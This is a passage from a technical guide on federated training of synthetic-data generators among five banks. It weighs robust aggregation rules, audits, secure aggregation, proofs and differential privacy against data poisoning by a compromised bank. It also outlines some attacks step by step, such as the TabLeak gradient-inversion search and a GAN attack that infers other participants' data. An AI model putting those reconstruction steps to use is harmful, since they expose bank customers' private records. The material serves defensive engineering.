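Averaging reduces the variance between the inputs by a factor of $s$, but one attacker spoils a whole bucket, so the share of bad inputs can grow by the same factor. The coordinator therefore needs a good estimate of the number of attackers. If it expects one in five banks to be attackers, the method allows buckets of two with the median but no bucketing with Krum.

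Bucketing can preserve a pattern that a minority of banks share, but not one that only one bank has. Suppose five banks are randomly split into three buckets, two pairs and one single, and the server takes the median of the bucket averages. Two banks share a pattern and send 1 for its parameter, while the other three send 0. The ordinary median is 0. With bucketing, the two banks land in different buckets in 80 percent of rounds, and the median is then 0.5. In the other rounds it is 0, so the long-run average is 0.4, which equals the honest mean. If only one bank has the pattern, only one bucket can contain it, and the median is 0 in every round.

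Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, replace the random buckets with nearest-neighbour mixing. The coordinator swaps each update for the average of its $n-f$ nearest updates, counting itself:

$$y_i=\frac{1}{n-f}\sum_{j=1}^{n-f}\Delta_{i:j},$$

where $\Delta_{i:j}$ is the $j$-th nearest update to $\Delta_i$. It then applies a robust rule to the mixed updates. For large federations, this brings the error of the median, Krum and the geometric median down to the best possible order. It also requires the coordinator to choose $f$.

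The earlier one-parameter example, in which banks A to E honestly send 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.2 and 5.0, shows both sides of the method. The coordinator prepares for one attacker, mixes the updates and takes the median:

| Bank D sends | Mean of the honest banks | Median | Mixing, then median |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.2 (honest) | 1.84 | 1.10 | 1.05 |
| −10 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| −2 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.25 |

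When D sends −10, its false update is further from the group than E's honest one, so mixing leaves out D, keeps E and recovers the honest mean exactly. When D sends −2, it is closer to the group than E is, so mixing leaves out E and includes D's false update in full. The method assumes that the attacker is the most extreme participant, so an attacker who knows that E is unusual can get past it by sending an update less extreme than E's.

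### Treating too much agreement as suspicious

*PRODIGY* (Ergisi, Maßny and Bitar, 2025) assumes instead that honest participants with different data will never agree too closely, while colluding attackers will. Its rule multiplies two scores for each participant. The first is higher when the participant's update is close to the others, leaving out the $f-1$ nearest and the $f$ farthest. The second is higher when the update's closest neighbours differ from one another. The coordinator drops the $f$ updates with the lowest products and averages the rest in proportion to their scores.

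In one test, ten participants, three of them attackers, trained a classifier on the CIFAR10 photographs. Random guessing would give 10 percent accuracy. The team divided the photographs using a Dirichlet split, a random division that gets more uneven as its parameter gets smaller, and set the parameter to 0.1. Each participant took ten local steps per round. The stealthy attackers all sent the average of the honest updates, shifted by a small multiple of the normal spread among those updates.

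| Rule | No attack | Stealthy shift | Flipped labels | Reversed updates |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Plain average | 75.3 | 14.5 | 58.8 | 10.0 |
| Mixing, then median | 77.1 | 11.7 | 58.0 | 67.8 |
| Mixing, then Krum | 74.1 | 14.1 | 57.8 | 67.8 |
| PRODIGY | 74.7 | 66.1 | 62.7 | 61.5 |

PRODIGY was the only one of these rules to withstand the stealthy shift, but its accuracy was lower against reversed updates. When the participants also smoothed their updates over time, the plain average had the highest accuracy against reversed updates, at 64.0 percent, compared with 46.7 percent for PRODIGY. Ergisi and colleagues compared the distances between updates in one such attack and found that an attacker's update was closer to one honest participant's update than another honest participant's was.

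The rule doesn't work for five banks with one suspect. With $f=1$, the group of closest neighbours consists of the participant alone, so it has no variation. Every bank's second score is therefore zero, and the final average divides zero by zero. In a larger federation, the rule would also penalise honest banks with nearly identical customers. It suits a federation that is more worried about several coordinated intruders than about one dishonest member.

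### Trusted reference data

Data from outside the participants' updates can settle what the updates can't. FLTrust, which did well in the 2025 benchmark, compares each participant's update with $\Delta_0$, the update that the coordinator computes from its own clean data. The trust score is the cosine of the angle between the two, or zero if the angle exceeds 90 degrees, and the coordinator averages the rescaled updates by trust:

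$$\Delta=\frac{\sum_i s_i\,\frac{\lVert\Delta_0\rVert}{\lVert\Delta_i\rVert}\,\Delta_i}{\sum_i s_i},\qquad s_i=\max\bigl(0,\cos(\Delta_i,\Delta_0)\bigr).$$

Whether this helps E depends on what the clean data contain. For example, in a model with two parameters, one for ordinary payments and one for X, suppose banks A to D send $(1,0)$ and E sends $(1,5)$. An equal average would move the X parameter by 1.0. If the coordinator's data lack X, its own update is $(1,0)$, E's trust score is 0.20, and the X parameter moves by only 0.05. The result would be the same if E had invented the pattern. If the data include enough examples of X to make the coordinator's update $(1,1)$, E's score rises to 0.83 and the X parameter moves by 0.32.

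Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning*, also keep a vetted data set on the server. Their method turns each update towards the trusted direction instead of lowering its weight. This preserves part of every update, but if the vetted data lack X, the method would turn E's update away from X.

*FedGuard* (Jiang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) needs far less clean data because it uses the data only to test how participants' models behave. The server picks a tiny seed set, 0.01 percent of all images, which every participant must include in its training, with each image repeated 100 times. An honestly trained model should have very high confidence on these images. Beforehand, the server trains 100 practice models, some honestly and some with known attacks, and fits a classifier that separates the two kinds by their confidence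 on the seed set. In every round, it excludes the participants whose models the classifier labels as attacks.

The main test had 30 participants, 27 of them malicious, who used seven kinds of attack at once. The Dirichlet parameter was 0.01, an extremely uneven split. The figures are accuracies in percent:

| Rule | Digits | Clothing | Traffic signs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Plain average, no attack | 97.3 | 85.9 | 99.2 |
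| FedGuard | 92.9 | 84.3 | 87.3 |
| Median | 64.0 | 56.1 | 0.3 |
| FLTrust, equally small clean set | 27.4 | 46.6 | 0.3 |

In a smaller test, closer in size to a group of banks, seven of eight participants were malicious. FedGuard selected none of the seven and reached 84.8 percent accuracy on digits.

These numbers don't fit the split well. At a parameter of 0.01, nearly all images of a given digit should end up with one participant, so three honest participants out of thirty should hold about one digit between them. A model trained on their data alone shouldn't recognise all ten. Either the actual split was milder than described or something else in the set-up helped, so the result needs repeating before a bank relies on it.

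Even a perfect version of FedGuard could not tell whether E is an unusual honest bank or a poisoner. If E's software trains properly on the seed records and on 2,000 invented ones, the model will be confident about the seed records, just as it would be if the 2,000 were real. The test is better suited to finding crude damage, such as reversed or random parameters. The same idea could be applied to a bank generator by checking each copy's loss on a few shared artificial records.

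### Reference data that the server generates

Competing banks may be unwilling to give a coordinator real payments. Two recent methods have the server generate its own reference data instead.

In *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Using Generative Adversarial Networks*, Zafar, Teixeira and Toor (2025) train a generator on the server using only the current shared classifier. The generator learns to produce inputs that this classifier assigns to a requested class. The server then tests every participant's model on these inputs and, in the version the team recommends, accepts only models that score above the average.

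With 100 participants, ten of whom took part in each round, this worked almost perfectly on similar data. On digits, accuracy stayed at 99 percent under four attacks, even with 30 percent of participants malicious. With a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1, the results became erratic:

| Data and attack | Plain average | Median | Server-made data |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Clothing, no attack | 85 | 83 | 10 |
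| Photographs, no attack | 69 | 70 | 71 |
| Photographs, 30% send random noise | 12 | 12 | 67 |
| Digits, 30% flip labels | 10 | 96 | 11 |

The paper describes the method as resilient to such data, but on clothing it did no better than guessing, even with no attacker. A threshold set at the average score also rejects at least one update whenever the scores differ. On photographs with similar data and no attack, it rejected 40 percent of honest updates, which would be two banks out of five in every round. Because the reference data come from the shared model, they can't be used to check anything that model hasn't learned, so if it hasn't learned X, the inputs used to judge E won't cover X.

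*FedFG* (Wang, Pan and Yao, 2026) is closer to the banks' task because its participants train a generator together. Each participant splits its classifier in two. The first part turns an image into a list of features and stays private. The participant shares the second part, which turns features into a class, along with a small generator that imitates the features.

The server averages the generators, produces artificial features for every class and runs each participant's shared classifier on them. It drops a participant whose accuracy is less than half the average. It also measures how far each participant's predictions are from everyone else's, and drops those above

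$$\text{median}+3\times1.4826\times\text{MAD},$$

where MAD is the median distance of the scores from their own median.

In tests with ten participants, three attackers and a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5, FedFG's accuracy on photographs was 51 to 53 percent under each of three attacks. Median aggregation reached 18 percent against reversed updates and about 40 percent against the other two attacks. The attacks began in round 20, after the server had learned a usable generator. When they began in the first round, FedFG failed in one case, with the digits split unevenly and 30 percent of participants reversing their updates.

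With only five banks, the cut-off can be very tight. Suppose the prediction distances are 0.10, 0.11, 0.12, 0.10 and 0.20, and the last belongs to E, an honest bank. The median is 0.11 and the MAD is 0.01, so the limit is 0.154 and the server drops E. Banks that want the generator itself face a second problem. Both of FedFG's checks examine the shared classifiers, so an intruder who altered only the generator could pass them. Wang and colleagues didn't report a test of this attack.

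### Evidence from outside the model

A group of five banks, unlike a federation of phones, can ask whether these payments happened, because each bank has a compliance department, auditors and a regulator.

Confirmed fraud cases are the most direct evidence that an unusual bank is honest. A payment from a victim at bank A to a mule account at bank E leaves a record at both banks. E could give the coordinator references for 50 such payments, and the sending banks could check whether the payments exist and whether the customers reported fraud. An employee who invents records at E can't create the matching ones at A. Swift's trial, in which banks checked intelligence on suspicious accounts across borders, suggests that such exchanges are practical. But confirmation takes time, so a new fraud scheme may have only a few proven cases when it first affects the model.

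An audit can test the records themselves. Before training, E sends the coordinator a hash of its table, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a record. If E's updates later raise questions, an independent auditor visits the bank and does three things:

1. The auditor recomputes the hash, to make sure that this is the table E trained on.
2. The auditor draws random records with X and traces each one to the original payment message and account file.
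3. The auditor reruns one round of training and compares the result with the update that E sent.

The second step exposes invented records and the third exposes an altered update. The auditor only needs to check a small sample of records. If a share $q$ of them is false, a sample of $s$ records will miss every false one with probability of about $(1-q)^s$. The auditor therefore needs 59 records for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false record if 5 percent are false, and 29 if 10 percent are. If the employee invented all of X, the first record is enough. Rerunning the training takes little compute, since one pass over E's data is only about 195 steps. An audit won't catch criminals who make real payments just to leave a pattern in the data, since those records are genuine.

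Banks can also reduce the disagreement by training separate generators for groups of similar banks. Karimireddy and colleagues mention earlier defences that cluster similar participants. If retail banks train with retail banks and trade banks with trade banks, honest updates lie closer together and a false one is easier to notice. But splitting five banks leaves very small groups. In a group of two, the coordinator can't tell which bank is lying, and in a group of three, one break-in affects a third of the members. Banks should form the groups from known facts about their business rather than from their updates, which an intruder could alter to change the grouping.

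Grouping also keeps X away from the banks that want it. For a disputed pattern, it is better to have E alone train a small extra generator, labelled with its origin. The other banks can add its output to their training data and remove it if an investigation finds that X is false. However, E's customers get weaker privacy, as with any generator trained at a single bank.

A person should contact bank E before the coordinator excludes it. The coordinator can point to the transaction codes or columns where E's update differs most and ask for an explanation and case references. While it waits for a reply, the coordinator can keep training with E's update clipped, or train two versions of the model, one with E and one without. Training two versions doubles the computation, but five banks can manage that for a few weeks.

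### Which mistake costs more

An alarm about E is probably false, even if the detector is good. Take the earlier assumption that each bank has a 5 percent chance of an undetected break-in. Suppose the detector flags a compromised E 90 percent of the time and an honest E 50 percent of the time, because its data are unusual. The chance that a flagged E is compromised is then

$$\frac{0.05\times0.9}{0.05\times0.9+0.95\times0.5}\approx 0.09 .$$

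Excluding E on the alarm alone would be wrong about ten times for every time it was right, so it makes sense only if admitting a poisoner does more than ten times as much harm as losing an honest E. Even if the detector flagged an honest E only 10 percent of the time, the chance of a real break-in after an alarm would be 32 percent.

The harm from misjudging E depends on what the other banks could learn from its unusual records. If E is honest and the coordinator excludes it, the generator loses X, and the other four banks will be unprepared for the scheme. Nobody will notice the loss, because a missing pattern raises no alarms. The criminals who use X would benefit from E's exclusion, so they have a reason to make E look suspicious.

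If the coordinator accepts an invented pattern labelled as fraud, the false alarms annoy customers, but investigators discover the mistake fairly quickly because they keep finding no fraud. The banks can then trace the alarms to X and remove it.

A false "legitimate" label is worse. If an intruder at E labeled real mule payments legitimate, detectors trained on the generator's output would learn to let X through. As with a missing pattern, there would be no alarms to investigate.

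The coordinator should therefore treat labels of "fraud" and "legitimate" differently. It can provisionally admit a new pattern that E labels as fraud while the auditors check a sample. If E labels a rare pattern as legitimate although it resembles known fraud, the coordinator should ask for evidence before admitting it. The coordinator should also save the shared model from before the pattern appeared, so the banks can return to that version if the evidence turns out to be false.

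## Checking updates that are encrypted or noised

A coordinator has to see bank E's update before it can question the bank about it. But updates can reveal a lot about a bank's customers, so the banks may want to hide them, and hiding them disables most of the defences described so far.

### What updates and shared models give away

A gradient depends on the records that produced it, so a curious coordinator can search for records that would produce the same one. Vero, Balunović and colleagues (2022), in *TabLeak*, did this with classifiers trained on tables:

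1. The coordinator makes up random rows and computes the gradient they would produce.
2. It adjusts the rows until this gradient matches the one that the participant sent. Categories can't change gradually, so the attack treats each one as a set of proportions and picks the largest at the end.
3. It repeats the search from several random starts, lines up the resulting rows and takes the median of each entry.
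4. It trusts the entries on which the searches agree. This step matters because a wrong row in a table looks as plausible as a right one.

On four data sets, the attack recovered 70.8 to 84.9 percent of the data from batches of 32 records. With batches of 128, it still recovered a quarter of the data with well over 90 percent accuracy.

A bank that takes 20 steps on batches of 512 mixes about 10,000 records into one update, which should make the search much harder. Taking one step per round is the simplest remedy for drift, but it makes the search easier again.

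Gradients from generative models can also reveal training data. *Gradient Inversion of Federated Diffusion Models*, a 2024 paper, describes such an attack on image diffusion models. A diffusion model's gradient also depends on the noise and timestep sampled for each record. One version of the attack is for a coordinator that knows both values, and another is designed for cases where participants keep them private, so keeping them private is not a sufficient defence on its own.

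Other participants can also try to learn about private data, although they see only the shared model. In *Federated Learning for Tabular Data* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), a malicious participant attacked a shared classifier by training a GAN that used a copy of the classifier as its discriminator. The generator learned to produce records that the classifier would assign to the target class. The attacker also added some of these records to its own training data under a wrong label, so the shared classifier had to learn the target class more precisely, which revealed more about it.

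In one test, two participants shared 5,000 customer records from a bank. Only 1 percent of the customers in the attacker's data had taken a personal loan, and their incomes appeared to range from 50 to 150 in the data set's units. After 1,000 rounds, the attack had corrected this range to about 100 to 200. In another test, the attacker had no records of state employees but estimated that 64 percent of them had secondary education and 34 percent higher education. The true figures were 58 and 39 percent. Its estimate of their gender ratio was badly wrong, probably because gender mattered little to the classifier. The attack reconstructs the distributions of columns, not individual customers' rows. The classifier's accuracy stayed above 97 percent, so monitoring accuracy would not have revealed the attack.

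With a shared generator, a bank can learn this much without an attack. Bank A knows its own distribution and can sample the mixture, so it can work out the mixture of the other four banks:

$$p_{-A}=\frac{p-w_A\,p_A}{1-w_A}.$$

If the mule-account pattern X appears in 200 of every million generated records and never at bank A, it must appear in 500 of every million records at the other banks. In a group of five, A may well guess which bank has the problem. Individual customers are also at risk. Wang and Ventre note that generators of financial tables can leak information through rare combinations of categories and extreme values. The unusual records that make E worth inviting are therefore also the hardest to protect.

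### Why a sum is not enough

Secure aggregation shows the coordinator only the sum of the updates. Gilbert (2022), in *Secure Aggregation Is Not All You Need*, explains the usual method, in which participants add large random masks that cancel out. Each pair of banks agrees on a secret random mask $m_{ij}$, which bank $i$ adds and bank $j$ subtracts:

$$y_i=\Delta_i+\sum_{j>i}m_{ij}-\sum_{j<i}m_{ji},\qquad \sum_i y_i=\sum_i\Delta_i .$$

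Each $y_i$ looks random, but the coordinator gets the exact sum. This suits a plain average and rules out nearly everything else. The following two sets of updates for one parameter have the same sum:

| | All honest | D poisoned |
|---|---:|---:|
| Bank A | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| Bank B | 2.0 | −0.1 |
| Bank C | 2.1 | 0.0 |
| Bank D | 2.0 | 10.0 |
| Bank E | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Sum | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Mean | 2.0 | 2.0 |
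| Median | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Krum | 2.0 | 0.0 |

The median and Krum would stop D, but they need to compare the individual values. A coordinator that sees only the sum has to treat the two cases alike.

Masking also makes weights harder to enforce, because each bank has to multiply its update by its weight before adding the masks, and the coordinator can't see whether the bank used the agreed weight.

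When the banks' data differ, the sum also hides less than it seems to. If only E's customers use some transaction code, the other four banks send zero for the parameters that encode it. For those parameters, the sum is E's own update multiplied by a weight that everyone knows.

Gilbert adds that secure aggregation usually relies on the server to give a true list of participants. A malicious server could group one real participant with fake ones, whose masks it knows, and so uncover the real participant's update. Five banks that know each other can prevent this by exchanging their keys directly.

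### Ways to check without looking

| Method | What it can check | Whom the banks have to trust | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of size | That an update is within a limit | No one, for the check itself | Much larger uploads |
| Robust rule on hidden updates | Whatever the rule compares | Several servers not to collude, or the holders of the key | Heavy computation |
| Sums within groups | Whether groups differ | The coordinator with small sums | Weaker privacy, no named culprit |
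| Trusted hardware | Anything a normal program can | The chip's manufacturer | Special machines and audits |

A zero-knowledge proof lets the coordinator verify that a statement is true without learning anything else. In *RoFL* (2021), participants prove that their hidden updates are within a limit, which can apply to the largest single parameter or to the length of the whole update. With a limit of 3 in the example above, D could no longer send 10.0. It could still send 3.0 and move the mean from 0 to 0.6, because the proof covers only the size of the update, not how the bank trained.

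For 262,000 parameters, the proof of length increased each participant's upload to 75 megabytes per round, 72 times the unprotected size. A proof for the largest parameter took 51 megabytes. If uploads with the length proof grew in proportion to the number of parameters, a network of 3 million, like that of Sattarov and colleagues, would require about 860 megabytes from each bank per round. That is manageable for 1,000 rounds, but 20,000 rounds of one step each would take 17 terabytes per bank. The banks would have to balance the total upload against the harm from drift when they use fewer rounds with more steps each.

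Checking only a random sample of the parameters saves work. *RoFL* assumes that a successful attack has to exceed the limit in at least 0.5 percent of the parameters, in which case about 3,700 random checks reduce the chance of missing it to one in 100 million. But an attacker who changes only 20 of the 3 million parameters, perhaps those for one transaction code, would escape these checks about 98 percent of the time.

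Later systems refine these proofs. *Armadillo* (2025) uses a single server and limits the random errors that participants use in encryption, since oversized errors could spoil the sum. In *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026), participants scale every update to the same length and prove they did so. Proof size grows only logarithmically, and each proof is valid for a single training round, so a bank can't reuse an old one.

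Several servers can share the checking instead. Each bank splits every number in its update into random parts that add up to it, and sends one part to each server. *PINE* (2023) lets the servers jointly check the length of each update while revealing to them only whether it passed and the sum of the updates. A central bank and a payment network could run one server each, since neither could read an update on its own.

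In principle, servers can compute any robust rule on numbers that they can't read. But Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan (2025) point out in *Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants* that cryptography handles averages efficiently but struggles with medians and nearest neighbours. Sorting five hidden values takes nine comparisons, so finding the median of each of 3 million parameters would take 27 million comparisons per round. Krum needs only ten distances between banks' updates, which consist mostly of multiplications, and a few comparisons. But Krum's result is one bank's complete update, so the servers would publish what the encryption was meant to hide. *ByzSFL* (2025) combines robust aggregation with zero-knowledge proofs, and notes that encryption complicates even a simple limit on an update's length.

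Secure sums within small groups are much simpler. Suppose the coordinator sees one sum for banks A and B and another for C, D and E. The group averages are 1.95 and 2.03 in the honest case, and 0.00 and 3.33 in the poisoned case, so the coordinator can tell something is wrong but not which bank to ask. Changing the groups every round would help to find the culprit, but it also exposes every bank's update. If the updates changed little between rounds, four different groupings could be enough to solve for all five. Groups are more useful in larger federations. With twenty banks in five groups of four, the coordinator could take the median of the group averages and withstand two bad groups.

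Trusted hardware avoids arithmetic on encrypted updates. The coordinator's program runs in a sealed part of a processor, where it decrypts the updates, applies the median or any other rule, and releases only the result. The chip signs a fingerprint of the program, so each bank can check what will run before sending anything. The program runs at close to normal speed, but researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from such chips, and the banks can't inspect the hardware themselves.

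Generators built from counts largely avoid the conflict, because the coordinator only needs a sum. A bank would have to prove that its counts are not negative and that they add up to its audited number of records. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a guide to private synthetic data, notes that many methods for tables are easy to federate. It also describes a method for text in which the server sends candidate records, the participants vote for those that resemble their own data, and the server uses the totals to choose the next candidates. The same proofs would work for these votes, because they are also counts.

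### A generator trained under encryption

Ghavamipour, Turkmen and colleagues (2023), in *Federated Synthetic Data Generation with Stronger Security Guarantees*, trained a federated GAN with homomorphic encryption, which lets a server add and multiply encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Four participants trained on small images of digits or clothing. Each encrypted its generator and discriminator, the server averaged them, and the participants decrypted the result. The team also tested adding noise to protect single records:

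| Protection | Participant, seconds per round | Server, seconds per round | Ten rounds, seconds |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 26 | – | 261 |
| Encryption | 36 | 115 | 1,531 |
| Noise | 78 | – | 784 |
| Both | 89 | 115 | 2,096 |

Encryption added about 10 seconds per round for each participant. The paper's summary gives the server's 115 seconds as the overhead for the entire training, but the figure must be per round, because ten rounds of 151 seconds (36 plus 115) take 1,510 seconds, which is close to the measured total.

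Encryption also increased the size of the discriminator from 0.4 to 708 megabytes and the generator from 1.2 to 709. Most of this increase appears to be fixed overhead, because the generator has almost three times as many parameters as the discriminator but is nearly the same size once encrypted. A larger model might therefore not grow by the same factor.

This overhead is acceptable for five banks, but the security assumptions are less acceptable. All participants share one key pair, so a bank that obtained another's encrypted update could read it. The system also assumes that everyone follows the protocol. An intruder at bank D could encrypt a poisoned update, and the server would include it in the average without being able to inspect it.

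### Hiding a record and hiding a bank

Encryption protects updates on their way to the average, but it doesn't limit what the finished generator reveals. Differential privacy does. A training method $\mathcal A$ has this property if, for any two data sets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one unit and any set $S$ of possible results,

$$\Pr[\mathcal A(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\mathcal A(D')\in S]+\delta .$$

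The privacy budget $\varepsilon$ limits how much one unit can change the probability of any result, and $\delta$ is a small allowance for exceeding that limit. One unit can make a result up to about 2.7 times as likely at $\varepsilon=1$, and up to about 22,000 times as likely at $\varepsilon=10$.

The usual method clips each unit's contribution to a maximum length $C$, then adds random noise in proportion to $C$. If the unit is a record, each bank clips every record's gradient during its own training. If the unit is a bank, someone has to clip the bank's whole update.

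The choice of unit makes an enormous difference. For an average over $N$ units, a standard formula puts the noise on each parameter at

$$\frac{C}{N}\cdot\frac{\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}}{\varepsilon}.$$

With $\varepsilon=1$, $\delta=10^{-8}$ and 3 million parameters, a single average needs this much noise:

| What the noise hides | $N$ | Noise per parameter | Length of the noise over all parameters |
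|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One bank | 5 | 1.2 $C$ | 2,100 $C$ |
| One record | 10,000,000 | 0.0000006 $C$ | 0.001 $C$ |

The average can be no longer than $C$, so the noise needed to hide one of five banks overwhelms the signal, while the noise needed to hide one of ten million records is barely noticeable. Both amounts are larger in practice because training takes many rounds that share one privacy budget. Hiding a customer with 100 payments takes about 100 times as much noise as hiding a single payment, but still far less than hiding a bank.

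Banks that don't trust the coordinator can each add the noise needed to protect their own records before sending an update. This raises the total noise by a factor of only $\sqrt5$, or about 2.2, if the banks are weighted in proportion to size. If they are weighted equally, the noise rises about twentyfold, because E has a fifth of the weight but few records among which to hide each one.

Hiding a bank also conflicts with the reason for inviting E. If a generator trained without E never produces X, the first term on the right of the definition is zero. Whatever the algorithm, the chance that a generated record shows X when E takes part is then at most $\delta$, or one in 100 million, instead of 200 in a million. *Personalized Federated Training of Diffusion Models with Privacy Guarantees* combines a shared model with personal models that stay with the participants, and guarantees privacy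 for each of them. It generated high-quality samples in tests on images, but its shared model can't reproduce any participant's data on its own, so the other four banks would still lack examples of X.

### FedTabDiff with a privacy budget

Sattarov, Schreyer and Borth (2024), in *Differentially Private Federated Learning of Diffusion Models for Synthetic Tabular Data Generation*, added noise to FedTabDiff to protect individual records. They trained it across five participants with different data, using privacy budgets of 0.2, 1 and 10, and also without noise. They then calculated a privacy score from three kinds of attack on the generated records: singling out a person, linking records through shared columns, and inferring a hidden column.

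At a budget of 1, this score improved by 34 percent compared with training without noise. Utility, measured as the accuracy of classifiers trained on the output, fell by 15 percent, and fidelity to the real columns by 14 percent. These figures contradict the claim in the paper's summary of better privacy "without compromising data quality". Smaller budgets gave more privacy but worse data.

With a privacy budget of 1 and participants whose data differed, the quality of the generated records declined beyond 100 local steps per round, which Sattarov and colleagues attribute to drift. More local steps also tended to raise the privacy risk in the generated records. However, fewer steps make it easier for a coordinator to reconstruct participants' records from unprotected updates. FedProx and two other alternatives to plain averaging made almost no difference to quality.

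These figures are averages over whole tables, so a loss of 15 percent could hide the complete loss of a rare pattern. *Diffusion and Flow Matching Models for Tabular Data* lists poorer coverage of minorities among the possible drawbacks of differential privacy. One reason is that clipping shortens large gradients the most, and unusual records usually have large gradients because the model predicts them badly. Another is that the noise is the same size for rare and common patterns, and a pattern with few records contributes too little to stand out from it.

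Under a privacy budget of $\varepsilon$, $k$ records can change the odds of any result by a factor of at most roughly $e^{k\varepsilon}$. At $\varepsilon=0.2$, that factor is only 2.7 for five confirmed cases of a new fraud scheme, so the generator can hardly learn the scheme. For the 2,000 records with X, the limit is too large to matter in practice, though clipping and noise may still weaken their effect.

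For the same reason, protecting single records does little against poisoning. It limits the harm from an employee who alters five records, but not from one who alters 2,000. An intruder who writes the update can skip the clipping. Clipping helps against poisoning when the coordinator, or a proof, enforces a limit on each bank's whole update. According to *PINE*, earlier research found this effective against a large family of realistic attacks. But in the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, clipping did little to stop hidden triggers.

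### Privacy and robustness together

Noise makes poisoning harder to detect because it spreads honest updates further apart, so a false one stands out less. Allouah and colleagues address both noise and poisoning with an algorithm called CAFCOR. It assumes that each pair of participants shares a secret random seed and that fewer than half are malicious. The coordinator has to follow the protocol but doesn't need to be fully trusted. It may try to read participants' updates, even by conspiring with the malicious ones.

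Each participant clips its gradient, then adds its own noise and a separate noise term shared with each other participant. One member of each pair adds the shared term and the other subtracts it, so it cancels in the sum. Unlike the masks in secure aggregation, this noise is small enough for the coordinator to recognise gross outliers. The coordinator repeatedly finds the direction in which the updates vary most and lowers the weights of the updates that contribute most to that variation. It keeps the weighted average for which the variation was smallest.

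The theory compares the error that privacy causes under different levels of trust. Leaving out constants and factors that are the same for all three:

| Federation | Own noise only, $1/n$ | CAFCOR, $(f+1)/n^2$ | Trusted coordinator, $1/n^2$ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 banks, 1 malicious | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| 100 participants, 5 malicious | 0.01 | 0.0006 | 0.0001 |

Shared seeds reduce the error about 17-fold for a hundred participants but only 2.5-fold for five banks.

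In the main test, 100 participants, five of them malicious, trained image classifiers. CAFCOR reached 83 percent accuracy on digits and 72 percent on clothing, the same as training with a trusted coordinator and no attackers. When each participant relied only on its own noise, accuracy was just over 30 percent. When the malicious participants also helped the coordinator spy, accuracy on digits fell by 8 percent.

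The privacy budgets covered each participant's entire data and were between 26 and 40. At 26.4, one participant can change the odds of a result by a factor of almost 300 billion, so the guarantee is very weak. The honest participants in this test also all had similar data. With honest updates of 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.2 and 5.0, the filter alone would return 1.05 if it were set to handle one attacker, which removes E's update of 5.0 as thoroughly as the median does.

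Five banks are therefore better off finding a coordinator they can trust than hiding their updates from it. A credit bureau or a central bank may already be entitled to see much of their customer data. If each bank adds noise to protect its own records, a coordinator that sees the individual updates can still clip them, compare their average with their median, and ask E about X. Without such a coordinator, the banks could use two independent servers and proofs of size, and leave the search for invented records to the auditors.

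## Testing the generator and tracing a fault

The banks can examine the finished generator's output even if the coordinator cannot see the updates. They should do this before anyone uses the output, with an acceptance test whose pass marks they set before training.

The banks also need to set records aside for the test. *PEG-Tab* (Li, Liu and Khalil, 2026), a method for checking generated records before release, splits each table into four non-overlapping parts for training the generator, calibrating the checks, testing privacy and measuring usefulness. Each bank in a federation needs to split its own records by customer rather than by payment, so that nobody appears in two parts. If bank E keeps a fifth of its records out of training, it has about 400 examples of the mule-account pattern X to test with.

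### The acceptance test

The test starts with the cheapest checks:

1. Compare how often each value of each column occurs in generated and real records.
2. Compare the pairs of columns that matter for fraud and credit.
3. Count known rare patterns, such as X.
4. Train a fraud detector on generated records and test it on real ones, separately at every bank.
5. Measure what the generated records disclose about real customers.

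A generator can do well on one step and badly on the next. In *Measuring Privacy Risks and Tradeoffs in Financial Synthetic Data Generation*, Zuo, Kang and colleagues (2026) trained several generators centrally on six public financial data sets. The largest covers 150,000 borrowers, some of whom later got into financial distress. In the table, the scores for columns and pairs run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of distressed borrowers and the share of other borrowers that a classifier labels correctly, so guessing scores 0.5.

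| Training data for the classifier | Borrowers in distress | Single columns | Pairs | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Real records | 6.68% | – | – | 0.594 |
| Gaussian copula (a statistical model) | 6.68% | 0.913 | 0.881 | 0.502 |
| TabDiff (diffusion) | 6.32% | 0.995 | 0.991 | 0.583 |
| CTGAN | 33.0% | 0.767 | 0.642 | 0.628 |
| TVAE (an autoencoder) | 1.86% | 0.932 | 0.770 | 0.666 |

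The copula reproduced the share of distressed borrowers exactly, but a classifier trained on its output did little better than guessing. A classifier trained on TVAE's output did better than one trained on the real records, and Zuo and colleagues can only speculate about why. A bank that chose TVAE for its classifier's score and then used the output to estimate losses would underestimate the distress rate by 72 percent.

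Noise added for privacy can remove a label almost completely. With a privacy budget of 5, a noisy version of TVAE reduced the rarer class to less than 0.05 percent of the output on five of the six data sets, although its real share in those five was 7 to 24 percent. Step 1 would reveal this immediately if someone checks the label column rather than an average over all columns.

### A gap of nine standard errors

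Suppose that 60 percent of the frauds in the reference data go to new payees, but only 50 percent of 2,000 generated frauds do. If the generator's true share were 60 percent, a sample of this size would have a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6\times0.4}{2000}}\approx0.011 .$$

The gap of 10 percentage points is about nine times as large, so chance can't explain it.

But the gap doesn't prove poisoning. If honest banks range from 45 to 70 percent, a bank at 60 percent could see this gap even if the generator reproduces the mixture of their data perfectly. The right reference is the pooled share, which the banks can get by adding up their counts. If the shares at banks A to E are 62, 45, 70, 50 and 55 percent, and frauds are proportional to records, the pooled share is 58 percent. The generator's share is still more than seven standard errors away from that, but the generator may have learned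 the relation badly without any poisoning.

Poisoning can distort the pooled share too, because a bank that altered its records will report altered counts. The reference then shifts along with the generator's output, and the generator passes the test. To catch this, the banks need to compare their shares with each other, with earlier years and with confirmed fraud cases.

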